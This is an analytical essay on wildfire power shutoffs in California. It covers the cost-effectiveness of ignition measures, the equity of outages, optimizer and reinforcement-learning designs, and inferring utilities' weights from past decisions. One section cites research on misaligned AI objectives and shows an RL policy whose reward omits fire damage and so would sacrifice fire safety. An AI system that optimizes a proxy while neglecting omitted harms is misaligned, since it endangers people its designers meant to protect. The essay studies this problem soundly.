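Warner and colleagues studied fires that started when vegetation touched PG&E's local lines between 2015 and 2023. They trained a machine-learning model on data from before the main prevention programs to predict each circuit's daily risk, then compared circuits and days with similar predicted risk. On high-risk days, fast-trip settings reduced ignitions by 82 percent (range 67 to 90 percent), and extra tree clearing reduced them by 48 percent (range 3 to 73 percent). They assumed that shutoffs and buried lines prevent all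 ignitions from vegetation contact.

They ranked the measures by cost per building saved. Fast-trip settings were cheapest, followed by fast-trip settings combined with shutoffs, then burying lines, then extra tree clearing. A rough calculation from their cost figures gives the same order:

| Measure | Yearly cost per mile of overhead line | Ignitions prevented | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
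| Fast-trip settings | $9,300 | 82% | $110 |
| Fast-trip settings and shutoffs | $19,900 | 82–100% | $200–240 |
| Burying the line | $93,750 | 100% | $940 |
| Extra tree clearing | $25,000 | 24% on average over ten years | $1,040 |

The first two rows include customers' outage losses, and no row includes financing costs. The tree-clearing figure is low because the researchers assumed the benefit declines to zero over ten years as the trees grow back. The figures are averages for PG&E's 25,000 miles of high-risk line. Burying only the most dangerous miles would give better value.

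Fast-trip settings also leave less fire damage for other measures to prevent. Burying lines costs about four times as much per building saved when fast-trip settings and shutoffs are already in place as when they are not. Warner and colleagues estimated that these two measures could reduce risk as much as PG&E's plan to bury 10,000 miles of line, for about $30 billion less.

The same logic applies to a single shutoff. If fast-trip settings prevent 82 percent of ignitions, a line with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire has a chance of about 1 in 5,600 with the settings on, and the benefit of cutting its power also falls by 82 percent. The settings may work less well in the extreme winds that lead to shutoffs, which the study did not test separately. They also cause six to seven million customer-hours of unannounced outages a year, which give someone on an oxygen concentrator no time to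 prepare. Warner and colleagues use the same prices for announced and unannounced outages.

They did not estimate the cost-effectiveness of covered wire because PG&E had installed too little of it. SDG&E expects to pay $1.31 million a mile for covered wire and $2.32 million a mile to bury lines. At those prices, covered wire removes more risk per dollar of construction if it prevents at least 56 percent of the ignitions that burying would. But it needs more inspection and tree trimming than buried lines, and customers on covered lines can still face shutoffs. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance argues that SDG&E underestimates how many fires covered wire prevents.

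### Who loses power

Burying a line raises every customer's bill a little, while the losses from a shutoff fall on the few who lose power. The shutoff protects everyone the fire might have reached, including people who kept their power. KCRW reported that in October 2019, PG&E agreed under pressure from the governor to pay only a fraction of its customers rebates of $100 per household and $250 per business.

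Vilgalys studied whether shutoffs from 2013 to 2021 fell more heavily on vulnerable communities. He matched the companies' shutoff records to maps of 5,411 circuits, about a fifth of which had lost power at least once. He gave each circuit two scores from 0 to 100, based on the neighborhoods it runs through. One measures social and economic disadvantage, including poverty, unemployment and rent burden. The other measures health risk, based on asthma, heart disease and low birth weight. He compared circuits during red flag warnings, with and without adjusting for population and weather.

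The results differ by company. Poorer circuits were more likely to lose power in PG&E's and SDG&E's areas but less likely to in SCE's. In the first two areas, the likelihood rose by roughly 1 percent for each point on the scale, so a circuit that scored 20 points higher was about a fifth more likely to be shut off. Circuits with greater health risk lost power more often in SDG&E's area and less often in PG&E's. Adjusting for population and weather did not change these patterns much.

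This does not show that the companies target poor areas. Vilgalys had no data on the condition of the lines and could not estimate how much damage a fire would have done. In PG&E's area, circuits serving poorer residents also had more frequent power-line fires, so those residents may have had more to gain from shutoffs. But neglected equipment could cause both the fires and the shutoffs. PG&E's models raise the risk estimate for lines awaiting repair, so if repairs took longer in poorer areas, residents there would lose power more often.

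Vilgalys also found that SCE's outages of more than 24 hours occurred on circuits serving somewhat poorer areas than its shorter ones. Because SCE assumes that every outage lasts 24 hours, it underestimates the harm more often in those areas.

### When a dollar means more to one household than another

A poor household would usually pay less than a rich one to avoid the same outage, because it has less to spend. A calculation that adds up these amounts therefore counts the poor household's hardship for less. Distributional weights correct for this by multiplying each household's loss:

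weight = (reference income / household income)^*e*

The exponent *e* describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. Economists often use values between 1 and 2. At 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. Here is an invented example with *e* at 1 and a reference income of $90,000:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
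| Income per household | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Amount each would pay to avoid the outage | $120 | $40 |
| Total without weights | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Weight | 0.6 | 3 |
| Total with weights | $72,000 | $120,000 |

If both circuits posed the same fire risk and the utility could keep only one on, it would choose A using the unweighted totals and B using the weighted totals.

Weights may make no difference to a shutoff decision on a single circuit, because if the same households would suffer both the fire and the outage, the weight multiplies both harms and cancels out. Weights matter when the fire would reach other people. Suppose the utility cuts power to the households on B to protect those on A, who live downwind. The outage then counts three times as much and the fire 0.6 times as much, so the chance of ignition needed to justify the shutoff is five times as high as it would be without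 weights.

SCE's flat price counts a day without power the same for rich and poor households, so it already works as a crude distributional weight. More accurate prices for businesses would correct its treatment of the grocery store, but would also make a model more likely to keep power on in commercial districts than in residential ones. Pricing each household's outage at what that household would pay to avoid it would favor richer neighborhoods, unless the utility also added distributional weights.

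## What should a learned decision aid optimize?

A decision aid should minimize the expected loss from fires plus the harm from outages, measured in the same unit, and should respect a few firm limits that protect people who could die without power. Existing research covers only part of this. Optimizers can choose which lines to shut off much better than a fixed risk threshold can, but the main ones measure fire risk with a hazard score that mostly ignores what would burn. Two studies from April 2026 train switching policies with no term for fire damage.

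### Choosing all the lines together

A threshold rule looks at each line separately and ignores how much electricity it carries. Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald (2020), in *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs*, proposed choosing all the lines at once. Their "optimal power shutoff" problem has this objective function:

maximize (1 − α) × *D* − α × *R*

*D* is the demand served, in megawatts. Each demand can have its own weight, so that a hospital counts for more than a shopping center. *R* is the total fire risk of everything left on. A line's risk is the sum, over the areas it crosses, of each area's fire-hazard value times a factor for how likely the line is to start a fire there. A line that is off has no risk. The parameter α runs from 0, where only served demand counts, to 1, where only fire risk does.

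The solution must also satisfy the grid's physical constraints. Supply must match demand everywhere, and no line may carry more than its limit. Power divides among the available lines according to their electrical properties, so shutting off one line can overload another.

Here is an invented network with one power plant and two towns. Town A needs 60 megawatts and Town B needs 40.

| Line | Route | Limit | Fire risk |
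|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plant to Town A | 100 MW | 20 |
| 2 | Plant to Town B | 100 MW | 50 |
| 3 | Town A to Town B | 25 MW | 10 |

The best choice of lines changes as α rises:

| α | Lines left on | Demand served | Fire risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 to 0.27 | 1 and 2 | 100 MW | 70 |
| 0.27 to 0.71 | 1 and 3 | 85 MW | 30 |
| 0.71 to 0.75 | 1 | 60 MW | 20 |
| Above 0.75 | None | 0 MW | 0 |

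Line 3 goes off first, although it is the safest, because the other two can serve both towns without it. Once α passes 0.27, line 3 comes back on and line 2 goes off, which leaves Town B with 25 of its 40 megawatts. A threshold rule would never produce this sequence, since it always cuts the riskiest line first. If Town B had a hospital and its demand counted triple, line 2 would stay on until α reached 0.53.

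Rhodes and colleagues tested the method on a model grid with 73 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. With every line on, the grid served 8,550 megawatts. The optimizer reduced the risk score by 57 percent and left only 10 megawatts of demand unserved, while applying a threshold to individual lines reduced the score by 55 percent and left 330 megawatts unserved. But the optimized grid had few spare routes left, so one more fault could black out customers the full grid would have kept supplied.

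The meaning of α depends on the scale of the risk scores. The hazard map in the test used scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4, and if these had all been multiplied by ten, the same α would have led to far more shutoffs. Rhodes and colleagues therefore solved the problem for every α from 0 to 1 in small steps and left the operator to pick a point on the resulting curve. This is a sensible way to present the options, but the operator still has to decide how many megawatts a point of fire risk is worth. Megawatts are also a poor measure of harm, because a factory that draws one megawatt counts as much as 1,250 homes at the average household use of 0.8 kilowatts.

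### How to score a line's fire risk

The hazard map gives a value for each square of land, and a long line crosses many squares with different values. The utility can only switch the whole line, so it needs one number for it. Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data*, compared six ways to get that number. They illustrated the problem with three lines, scored here in four of the six ways:

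| Measure | Short line | Medium line | Long line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value on the line | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average value | 50 | 67 | 60 |
| Sum of all values | 150 | 330 | 420 |
| Sum of high values only | 100 | 285 | 200 |

The long line has the highest total risk, the medium line has the highest average risk, and all three lines have the same maximum risk. Changing the risk measure can therefore change which line is shut off, even if α stays the same.

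Piansky and colleagues tested a threshold rule on a realistic model of California's transmission grid, with about 9,000 buses and a year of real hazard maps. Each day, the rule cut every line above the 95th percentile of risk. Over the year, it switched off 6,376 different lines at least once when they measured a line's risk by the highest value along it, but only 1,206 when they used the sum. The sum still left more demand unserved because it picked out long lines. With any of the risk measures, optimization left about 80 percent less demand unserved than the threshold rule at the same total risk.

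The researchers did not name a best measure. The sum has one advantage, because the expected loss from a line is also a sum:

expected loss = sum over all squares of (chance of a fire starting there × loss from that fire)

But the hazard index is a poor substitute for either factor. Piansky and colleagues assumed that a fault was equally likely everywhere, because the data to do better are scarce. The index measures how easily a large fire could develop, so a high value in an empty valley counts as much as the same value beside a town. The California utilities already estimate both factors, so a decision aid could use those estimates directly.

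### What a faster solver adds

Solving the problem for a grid of California's size can take 24 hours, too long for a forecast that changes daily. *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (Huang, Dilkina and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to speed it up. The researchers collected good solutions to 432 difficult daily problems and trained a neural network to predict which lines would stay on. A conventional solver then held the most confident predictions fixed and solved for the rest.

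On 54 new problems with a 30-minute limit, the solver's average score was 15.1 with the network's help and 29.6 without it. The score added unserved demand to a small penalty for switching, so lower was better. The conventional solver still did somewhat better when it had 24 hours.

The neural network speeds up the solver but does not help determine what it should optimize. Huang and colleagues took the objective from earlier work, used the highest hazard value as each line's risk, and capped total risk at the level a threshold rule would have left. They took no steps to keep power on for critical customers. If the objective undervalues those customers, the faster solver will still produce the wrong answer.

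A fast solver could still help a utility choose how to weigh fire risk against outage harm. If each solution takes minutes, the utility can try a dozen different weights before the wind arrives, and its officer can see which shutoffs appear in every solution and which depend on a disputed weight.

### A policy with no fire in its score

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule for picking actions, to raise its reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Raut, Zhao and Moreira, 2026) uses this method to train a policy that operates the switches on a local distribution grid over 24 hours.

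The policy's input, or state, consists of which lines still work, which switches are closed and how much power each bus needs. It does not include the wind. The action is a new setting for all the switches. On the 54-bus grid, 11 lines have switches, and the rule that the grid must not contain loops leaves 324 possible settings. The reward is the negative of three costs:

reward = −(cost of energy bought) − (cost of switching) − (penalty for demand not served)

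Lines in the fire-prone area fail at random, and a failed line stays out for the rest of the day. The chance of failure depends on how much power the line carries. Earlier optimizers assumed that this chance rises in a straight line with the power flow, but Raut and colleagues cite evidence that it can jump at a threshold. Their method can learn from a simulator with any such curve, which was the point of the study. They compared the learned policy with two fixed plans, one that assumed a straight line and one that ignored the effect of power flow:

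| Test | Policy | Average cost | Average line failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 buses, jump at 60% of capacity | Learned | $1,703 | 0.34 |
| | Fixed, straight line | $1,842 | 0.25 |
| | Fixed, flow ignored | $5,333 | 0.66 |
| 138 buses, extreme fire weather | Learned | $327,615 | 0.20 |
| | Fixed, straight line | $396,996 | 1.14 |
| | Fixed, flow ignored | $1,136,818 | 11.06 |

The learned policy had the lowest cost in both tests. In the harder test, it also had 82 percent fewer failures than the better fixed plan because it shut off power to four groups of customers, which kept power off the dangerous lines.

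In the first test, the learned policy came out $139 a day ahead, although it had 0.09 more line failures per day. That difference in failures could be chance, as it amounts to 18 over 200 simulated days. But the policy's advantage would disappear if each extra failure did more than about $1,500 of damage that the reward leaves out, and a failure that starts a fire can do millions.

For example, suppose a circuit at the end of a line uses one megawatt, and the prices are those of the 138-bus test, $200 per megawatt-hour for energy and $2,000 for demand not served. Cutting the circuit for 24 hours costs $48,000. If the line stays on and is certain to fail after one hour, the cost is $46,200, with $200 for the first hour of energy and $46,000 for the other 23 hours. Leaving the line on therefore scores better, even if the failure burns down a town, because the score doesn't include fire damage.

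Under this reward, a policy learns to cut power only when doing so prevents a larger outage or saves money on the grid. It would have no reason to shut off a line that runs up a canyon and supplies nobody beyond it, even though such lines are obvious candidates for a real shutoff. Southern California Edison's Cojo circuit, with 12 customers and simulated fire losses of $34.5 million, would barely affect the reward.

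The omission does not invalidate the study. Raut and colleagues scored all three policies on the same costs to learn how the shape of the failure curve affects them, and the comparison answers that question. It would matter if a utility used the policy for real shutoffs. The reward would then need a fourth term:

fire cost = line failures × chance that a failure starts a fire × loss from the fire

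If 1 percent of failures started a $50 million fire, each failure would cost $500,000 on average, more than the learned policy's daily cost on the 138-bus grid. The policy's state would also have to include the weather, which Raut and colleagues plan to add.

The prices in the 54-bus test need checking too. The paper lists $10 per megawatt-hour for both energy and demand not served, which would make an outage almost free. But the plan that ignored power flow cost about three times as much as the others, so the simulation probably used two different prices.

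Zhao, Raut and colleagues (2026), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires*, used the same three costs with a different method. Their state also records whether a fire has reached each line, but only because a burning line stops carrying power. They planned for the worst of three assumptions about how easily lines fail. On the 54-bus grid, this lowered the average cost to $357, from $500 under a plan that ignored the effect of power flow. The cost of the worst 5 percent of runs fell from $2,000 to $1,822. Those runs are the ones with the highest operating costs, mostly from outages, so a policy can do well on them and still allow the most destructive fires.

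### Why optimization sacrifices what the score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about machine objectives that include only some of the goods a person cares about. In its model, all the goods draw on a limited resource. If the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of an omitted good were left, the machine could still trade a little of it for more of an included one, so it would not have finished optimizing.

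In one of their examples, the squares of four goods can sum to at most 100. Suppose each good starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. A machine that counts only two of the goods raises each of those to about 7.1 and drives the other two to zero. This raises the machine's score from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the person's total from 20 to 14.1.

In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the person's total can fall without limit if the omitted goods can fall far enough and no gain in the counted ones can make up for the loss.

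Power shutoffs fit the model only in part. Line failures cause both outages and fires, so a good score on outages often goes with fewer fires, and the policy on the 138-bus grid did reduce failures. Fire safety, which the objective omits, suffers where preventing outages does not also prevent fires, as on the circuit at the end of a line.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is for the person to revise the objective regularly as the state of the world changes. This works for frequent harms, such as complaints about late warnings, but catastrophic fires are too rare. A utility that waited for one before adding a missing term to the objective would be too late to prevent the damage from that fire.

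Later work treats a wrong objective and a lack of information as separate problems that make each other worse. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a model cannot distinguish the proxy it optimizes from the task its designers intended. In a shutoff, even an objective that heavily weights device users would protect only those the utility knows about.

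### One storm, four circuits

The main designs are easiest to compare on a single case. These four circuits are invented, with outage harm at $4,000 per customer per day, close to SCE's figure:

| Circuit | Customers | Outage harm | Chance of a fire | Loss from a fire | Expected fire loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canyon | 200 | $0.8 million | 1% | $200 million | $2.0 million |
| Foothill | 2,000 | $8.0 million | 2% | $150 million | $3.0 million |
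| Grassland | 600 | $2.4 million | 4% | $2.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Ridge | 300 | $1.2 million | 1% | $150 million | $1.5 million |

Six people on Ridge depend on breathing devices and have no backup power. Canyon has already lost power three times this season. Each design leads to a different shutoff (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Design | Circuits cut | Outage harm | Expected fire loss left | Total |
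|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shutoff | None | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Lowest expected loss | Canyon, Ridge | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Lowest average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes | Canyon, Foothill, Ridge | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Assume every line starts a fire | All four | 12.4 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Total chance of ignition at most 4% | Grassland | 2.4 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Lowest expected loss, but never cut device users without backup | Canyon | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
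| Lowest expected loss, but at most three cuts per season | Ridge | 1.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

The last column gives both harms equal weight, so the expected-loss design has the lowest total by definition. The differences from that total show how much worse each of the other designs does on that measure.

A weighted sum is the expected-loss design with the fire side multiplied by a chosen number. As that number rises, the model shuts off power to Canyon at 0.4, Ridge at 0.8, Foothill at 2.7 and Grassland at 24. Anyone can see these switching points and argue about them, which is the main advantage of this design. Its weakness is that enough small harms can always outweigh a grave one. If a circuit has many thousands of customers, their combined inconvenience can justify almost any risk to the few homes beside the line. The sum also does not account for who has already suffered, and its results depend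 on accurate estimates. Ridge would no longer qualify for a shutoff if the fire loss there were $119 million instead of $150 million.

### Expected loss or the worst cases?

By expected loss, a 1 percent chance of losing $200 million is equal to a certain loss of $2 million. Many people would pay more than $2 million to avoid the gamble, because a fire that destroys a whole town also takes away the jobs, schools and neighbors that survivors need to recover. A tail measure accounts for this because it depends only on the worst outcomes.

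The choice of tail matters, however. The third design in the table uses the average loss in the worst 5 percent of outcomes. No circuit here has more than a 4 percent chance of a fire, so the worst 5 percent includes every possible fire, large or small, along with some days without one. For Canyon, the average is $40 million:

(1% × $200 million) / 5% = $40 million

This equals the expected fire loss multiplied by 20, as it does for the other three circuits. The measure therefore gives more weight to all fires and doesn't single out catastrophes.

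A narrower tail does single them out. Suppose nine out of ten fires on Foothill would cause $50 million in damage and the tenth would cause $1.05 billion, which still averages $150 million. The average loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes is then $1.05 billion. But the decision depends entirely on the estimate for the most extreme fire, the hardest one to get right.

The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a staff draft from May, examines whether utilities' models handle extremes like the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Energy Safety put this question to the board, a state panel of experts, after those fires. The most common fire-spread models use equations that researchers derived in a laboratory with winds below 12 miles per hour, which corresponds to roughly 30 miles per hour outdoors. Gusts in the Los Angeles fires reached 70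 to 80 miles per hour, and nearly 100 in places. The equations also do not explicitly account for embers, which can carry a fire far ahead of its front.

Earlier work by the board found that even updated fire-spread models misjudge the speed of a fire by 37 percent on average. A fire that spread evenly in all directions and moved 37 percent faster than predicted would cover 88 percent more land than predicted. PG&E itself reported a "poor correlation" between simulated fires and the number of buildings that real ones destroyed. Technosylva, which runs the simulations, objected that its models capture wind-driven fires particularly well and that it had evaluated them on more than 5,000 fires. The board's staff replied that the study Technosylva cited counted any wind above 18.6 miles per hour as high.

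The staff draft recommends caution about decisions that rest on absolute risk figures, such as a loss in dollars. It also recommends that utilities compare how their circuits rank by expected loss with how they rank by maximum or tail loss. The CPUC requires expected values in its utility risk framework but lets companies add a tail analysis. SCE has used maximum values in its planning.

These recommendations concern long-term planning. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board made none about the models utilities use during a shutoff, partly because experts can correct those models with live information. The draft also notes that once a result is over the threshold, how far over may not affect the decision. That reasoning suits a threshold rule, but an optimizer that compares fire loss with outage harm uses the absolute size of both. The board's caution about planning models should therefore also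 apply to such an optimizer.

The most practical approach is to optimize expected loss and show the tail result beside it. Both designs cut power to Canyon and Ridge and leave Grassland on. They disagree about Foothill, so the officer in charge should use the available time to consider that area. The aid could show that cutting power to Foothill makes sense if its fire loss is at least $400 million. A fire scientist can judge whether the loss would reach that amount more easily than they can judge an abstract level of risk aversion.

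### Caps on fire risk

The optimizers in Piansky et al. and Huang et al. minimize unserved demand subject to a cap on total fire risk. With a cap, an operator doesn't have to state how many megawatts a point of risk is worth, and may find the maximum risk level easier to explain to the public.

A cap works badly if it limits the wrong quantity. In the four-circuit case, the chances of a fire add up to 8 percent. Bringing them down to 4 percent with the least outage harm means cutting power to Grassland, where a fire would do little damage. The result is worse than no shutoff, since 600 customers lose power and the three circuits where a fire would be disastrous stay on.

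A cap on expected fire loss is better but can still produce odd choices near its limit. With the cap at $3.1 million, the optimizer cuts power to Canyon and Ridge. At $3.0 million it also cuts Grassland, which adds $2.4 million of outage harm to remove the last $0.1 million of fire loss. No weight would produce this choice, because a weighted sum always cuts Foothill before Grassland. Under a cap, the exchange rate between the two harms is implicit and can jump from one night to the next. An aid that uses a cap should therefore report how much outage harm the last reduction in fire loss added.

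### Firm protection for people without backup

The case for a constraint is strongest for people who could die within minutes or hours of losing power. A decision aid that optimizes a weighted sum would allow their deaths if enough other people benefited, and the estimate of that benefit might come from a poor fire simulation. Rhodes and colleagues' formula can give a hospital's demand more weight, but they set all the weights to one in their test, and a home oxygen concentrator uses too little power to noticeably change a total measured in megawatts.

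A rule against ever cutting power to device users without backup would keep Ridge on. That seems reasonable when the chance of a fire is 1 percent. If the wind rose and the chance reached 20 percent, the expected fire loss would be $30 million, but the rule would still keep the line on, even though the six device users it is meant to protect would be among the people in the fire's path.

The result changes if the utility instead puts a dollar value on the danger. Suppose each of the six has a 1 percent chance of dying in the outage, and the utility values a death at $13 million. That adds $0.78 million to the harm of cutting Ridge, for a total of $1.98 million. This is more than the $1.5 million expected from a fire, so the line stays on. Now suppose the aid can also recommend delivering home batteries. Even at $20,000 per household, the price the Mussey Grade Road Alliance used, six batteries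 cost $120,000. If they remove the danger, the total harm of cutting Ridge, including the cost of the batteries, falls to $1.32 million, and the shutoff is worthwhile again.

The constraint should therefore apply to preparation. The aid may recommend cutting a circuit only after someone has confirmed that every known device user there has working backup power or a place to go. If time runs out first, the aid should list the people not yet reached alongside the fire risk and leave the decision to the officer in charge.

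### Sharing the outages

An optimizer that always minimizes total harm may cut the same few circuits in every storm. In *Sharing the Load*, Kody, West and Molzahn (2022) tested three ways to spread outages more evenly. One limits the power lost at the worst-off bus, another adds a larger penalty for cutting a bus that has already lost a lot of power, and the third narrows the gap between the most and least affected buses. They simulated ten days of high fire risk in June 2021 on a 73-bus grid and let each method add at most 5 percent to the remaining fire risk.

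Without a fairness term, 13.7 percent of demand went unserved. Penalizing repeated cuts more heavily raised this to 14.7 percent and spread the outages much more evenly. One version of the third method raised it to 43.7 percent. Kody and colleagues suspect that the optimizer narrowed the gap in outages between places by cutting power to some that could have kept it. For example, if one town has been without power for ten hours and another for two, cutting the second town's power for eight more hours would make their totals equal without helping either town.

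The better method reduces the weight it gives past outages by a tenth each day, so after a month an outage counts for only about 4 percent of its original amount. Real shutoffs are often weeks apart, so a utility that wanted to share the burden over a season would need to reduce the weight more slowly. The method also compares buses by megawatts lost, which is a poor measure of how hard an outage is on the people there.

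Fairness terms work best where shutting off any of several sets of lines would reduce fire risk by about the same amount, as on a transmission grid with many alternative routes. That isn't the case for Canyon, because cutting power to Grassland instead would not make Canyon any safer. Sparing Canyon because it has already lost power three times would avoid $0.8 million of outage harm but leave $2.0 million of expected fire loss in place. Its residents have a fair complaint, but batteries, compensation or an early place in the line-burying program would address it better than rotating the shutoffs.

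### What the aid may recommend

The list of available actions can matter as much as the objective. The designs in the table can only leave power on or shut it off, but PG&E can also use fast-trip settings. Warner and colleagues estimate that these settings prevent 82 percent of ignitions from vegetation contact on high-risk days. If they prevented the same share of ignitions here, and the chances in the table did not already include their effect, the expected fire loss would fall to $0.36 million on Canyon and $0.27 million on Ridge. Both losses are below the harm of an outage, so the expected-loss design would not shut off anyone's power.

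Cutting power to Canyon becomes worthwhile again if the settings prevent less than 60 percent of ignitions, and cutting power to Ridge does if they prevent less than 20 percent. On circuits like these, measuring how well the settings work in extreme winds could affect the recommendation more than a moderate change in the weights would.

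## Can the right weights be learned from past shutoff decisions?

Past shutoff decisions can rule out some weights, but they cannot identify the right ones. A model trained on these decisions can learn to predict what a utility will do, and an analyst can sometimes infer a range of weights that would explain the utility's choices. But even if the analyst recovered the exact weights the utility used, they might not be the ones it should have used.

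### Copying decisions or inferring their purpose

Imitation learning trains a model to make the same choice that a person made in similar circumstances. Inverse optimization searches for an objective function that would make the person's choices the best available. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews the method, which researchers have used to estimate drivers' route preferences and the goals behind medical treatments. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for an objective that explains linked decisions, such as whether to cut power, wait or restore it in each hour of a storm.

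Two invented circuits show how the approaches differ:

| | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast gusts | 55 mph | 45 mph |
| Customers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Customer minutes lost in a 24-hour shutoff | 1.44 million | 2.88 million |
| Chance of a fire | 1% | 0.5% |
| Homes a fire would destroy | 100 | 100 |
| Expected homes lost | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility's decision | Cut | Leave on |

An imitation model might learn to cut power when gusts exceed 50 miles per hour. Inverse optimization looks for *w*, the number of customer minutes that count as much as one home:

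- Cutting Oak makes sense if *w* × 1 > 1.44 million, so *w* is above 1.44 million.
- Leaving Pine on makes sense if *w* × 0.5 < 2.88 million, so *w* is below 5.76 million.

Suppose a third circuit has the same gusts and expected fire loss as Oak but 10,000 customers. The imitation model would shut it off. That would cause 14.4 million customer minutes of outage, so leaving it on is better under every weight in the inferred range.

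Real decisions are rarely this consistent. If the utility had also kept power on for a 500-customer circuit with an expected loss of one home, *w* would have to be below 720,000, which contradicts the decision on Oak. When decisions conflict, the analyst can choose the *w* that minimizes how much worse, on average, each decision scored than the best alternative.

### A model trained on the utilities' reports

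Research on shutoffs usually assumes an objective instead of inferring one. For example, *Reinforcement Learning based Proactive Control for Transmission Grid Resilience to Wildfire* (2021) assumes that operators want to minimize the value of lost load until the emergency ends. No published study appears to have applied inverse optimization to California's shutoff records.

*Data-Driven Analysis of Wildfire Post-Event Reports* (Khan, Mohsenian-Rad and Parvania, 2025) came closer to imitation, although it was meant to explain the utilities' decisions. Its data were PG&E and SDG&E records from 2021 to 2024, each covering one circuit on one day. A record counted as "executed" if the company cut power and "canceled" if it warned customers and then called off the shutoff. Cancellations made up 11.4 percent of the records.

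The researchers trained a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. Its inputs were forecasts of wind, temperature, humidity, vegetation moisture and fire behavior, along with the potential for trees to hit the lines. They trained it on 70 percent of PG&E's records and tested it on the rest.

The model was right 92.5 percent of the time, but always predicting "executed" would have been right 88.6 percent. The published percentages fit a test set of 160 records with 18 cancellations. The model correctly classified nine of those cancellations and misclassified three executed shutoffs as cancellations, so it got 148 records right, six more than always predicting "executed" would have. A more flexible method, XGBoost, reached 97.5 percent, which is stronger evidence that the decisions are predictable.

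Khan and colleagues also trained a version that gave more weight to PG&E shutoffs resembling San Diego's. It identified 84 percent of cancellations, but its overall accuracy fell to 80.6 percent, and only 35 percent of the cancellations it predicted were real. The narrow margin of error reported for this version would require about 550 test records, so the test may have included records from its training. Choosing between the two versions requires deciding how much weight to give missed cancellations relative to falsely predicted ones.

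Removing groups of inputs from the standard model had these effects:

| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 93.1% |
| Without weather | 90.6% |
| Without vegetation moisture | 88.7% |
| Without fire behavior | 93.8% |
| Without the utilities' own risk scores | 93.1% |

Vegetation moisture was the most useful group of inputs. Without it, the model did no better than making the same guess every time. Removing the utilities' risk scores, which include the ignition probability, made almost no difference.

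The researchers then sorted 533 records into four groups by the utilities' risk measures. In three groups, with 381 records between them, every circuit lost power. The fourth group had low ignition probabilities and included both shutoffs and cancellations. Khan and colleagues give its execution rate as 19.7 percent, which would mean about twice as many cancellations as they report elsewhere. The figures would agree if the 19.7 percent is an average of labels, with +1 for a shutoff and −1 for a cancellation. In that case, the group had 91 shutoffs and 61 cancellations, so about 60 percent of its circuits lost power.

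### Did customer harm affect the decisions?

The model's listed inputs include no measure of harm to customers, such as how many people would lose power, for how long, or how many of them use medical devices. Its accuracy without this information is consistent with the utilities' published criteria, which mostly describe weather and fire danger.

That does not show that harm had no weight, because the data include only circuits whose customers had already received a warning. If a company ruled out shutting off large circuits with moderate fire risk before sending any warnings, those decisions would be missing from the data, and harm would seem irrelevant among the circuits that remained.

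Many cancellations may also have little to do with the trade-off between fire risk and outage harm. In July 2026, PG&E had 24 distribution circuits on its shutoff list and cut power to 16. The risk-benefit ratio was above one for all 24, so that threshold cannot explain why the other eight kept their power. The final decision depends on live weather, so a model that uses forecasts must partly predict whether the forecast was right.

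Utilities can also reduce harm without sparing a whole circuit. In the same event, PG&E used measures such as switching and temporary generators to keep power on for about 22,784 customers who would otherwise have lost it. One was a wheelchair user in Lockwood who could not move their large animals. Labeling each circuit only "executed" or "canceled" does not record this kind of decision.

A direct test would add each circuit's customer count and Medical Baseline enrollment to the inputs and check whether predictions improve. But with only 61 cancellations, the test could easily miss a modest effect.

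### Why many weights fit the same decisions

Doubling every weight leaves the best decision unchanged, so analysts can learn only the ratios between weights from past decisions. They also have to exclude setting all weights to zero, which would make every decision equally good. When a range of weights fits the decisions, a common method described by Chan and colleagues picks the weights closest to an earlier estimate, so the result depends partly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

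SDG&E's records pose a more serious problem because they include only executed shutoffs. If Oak were the only record, any *w* above 1.44 million would fit, including one so high that no outage could ever outweigh a fire. Only decisions to leave the power on can set an upper limit. Without such decisions in San Diego's records, the standard model reached 100 percent accuracy by labeling every record a shutoff, so that score means little, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

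Probabilities are also hard to separate from values, as the different policies of Los Angeles and SCE showed. If the officer thought Oak had a 0.1 percent chance of a fire instead of 1 percent, cutting its power would imply a *w* above 14.4 million.

Southern California Edison's wind thresholds show how an analyst could confuse the two. Suppose gusts reach 50 miles per hour on two circuits with the same number of customers and homes, but one has bare wire and the other has covered wire. The gusts exceed the company's starting threshold for bare wire but not the one for covered wire, so the company might shut off only the bare-wire circuit. An analyst who didn't know the wire types might conclude that the company cared more about the homes on that circuit. Southern California Edison (2026) also lists two circuits with thresholds of only 18 to 27 miles per hour because of their outage history.

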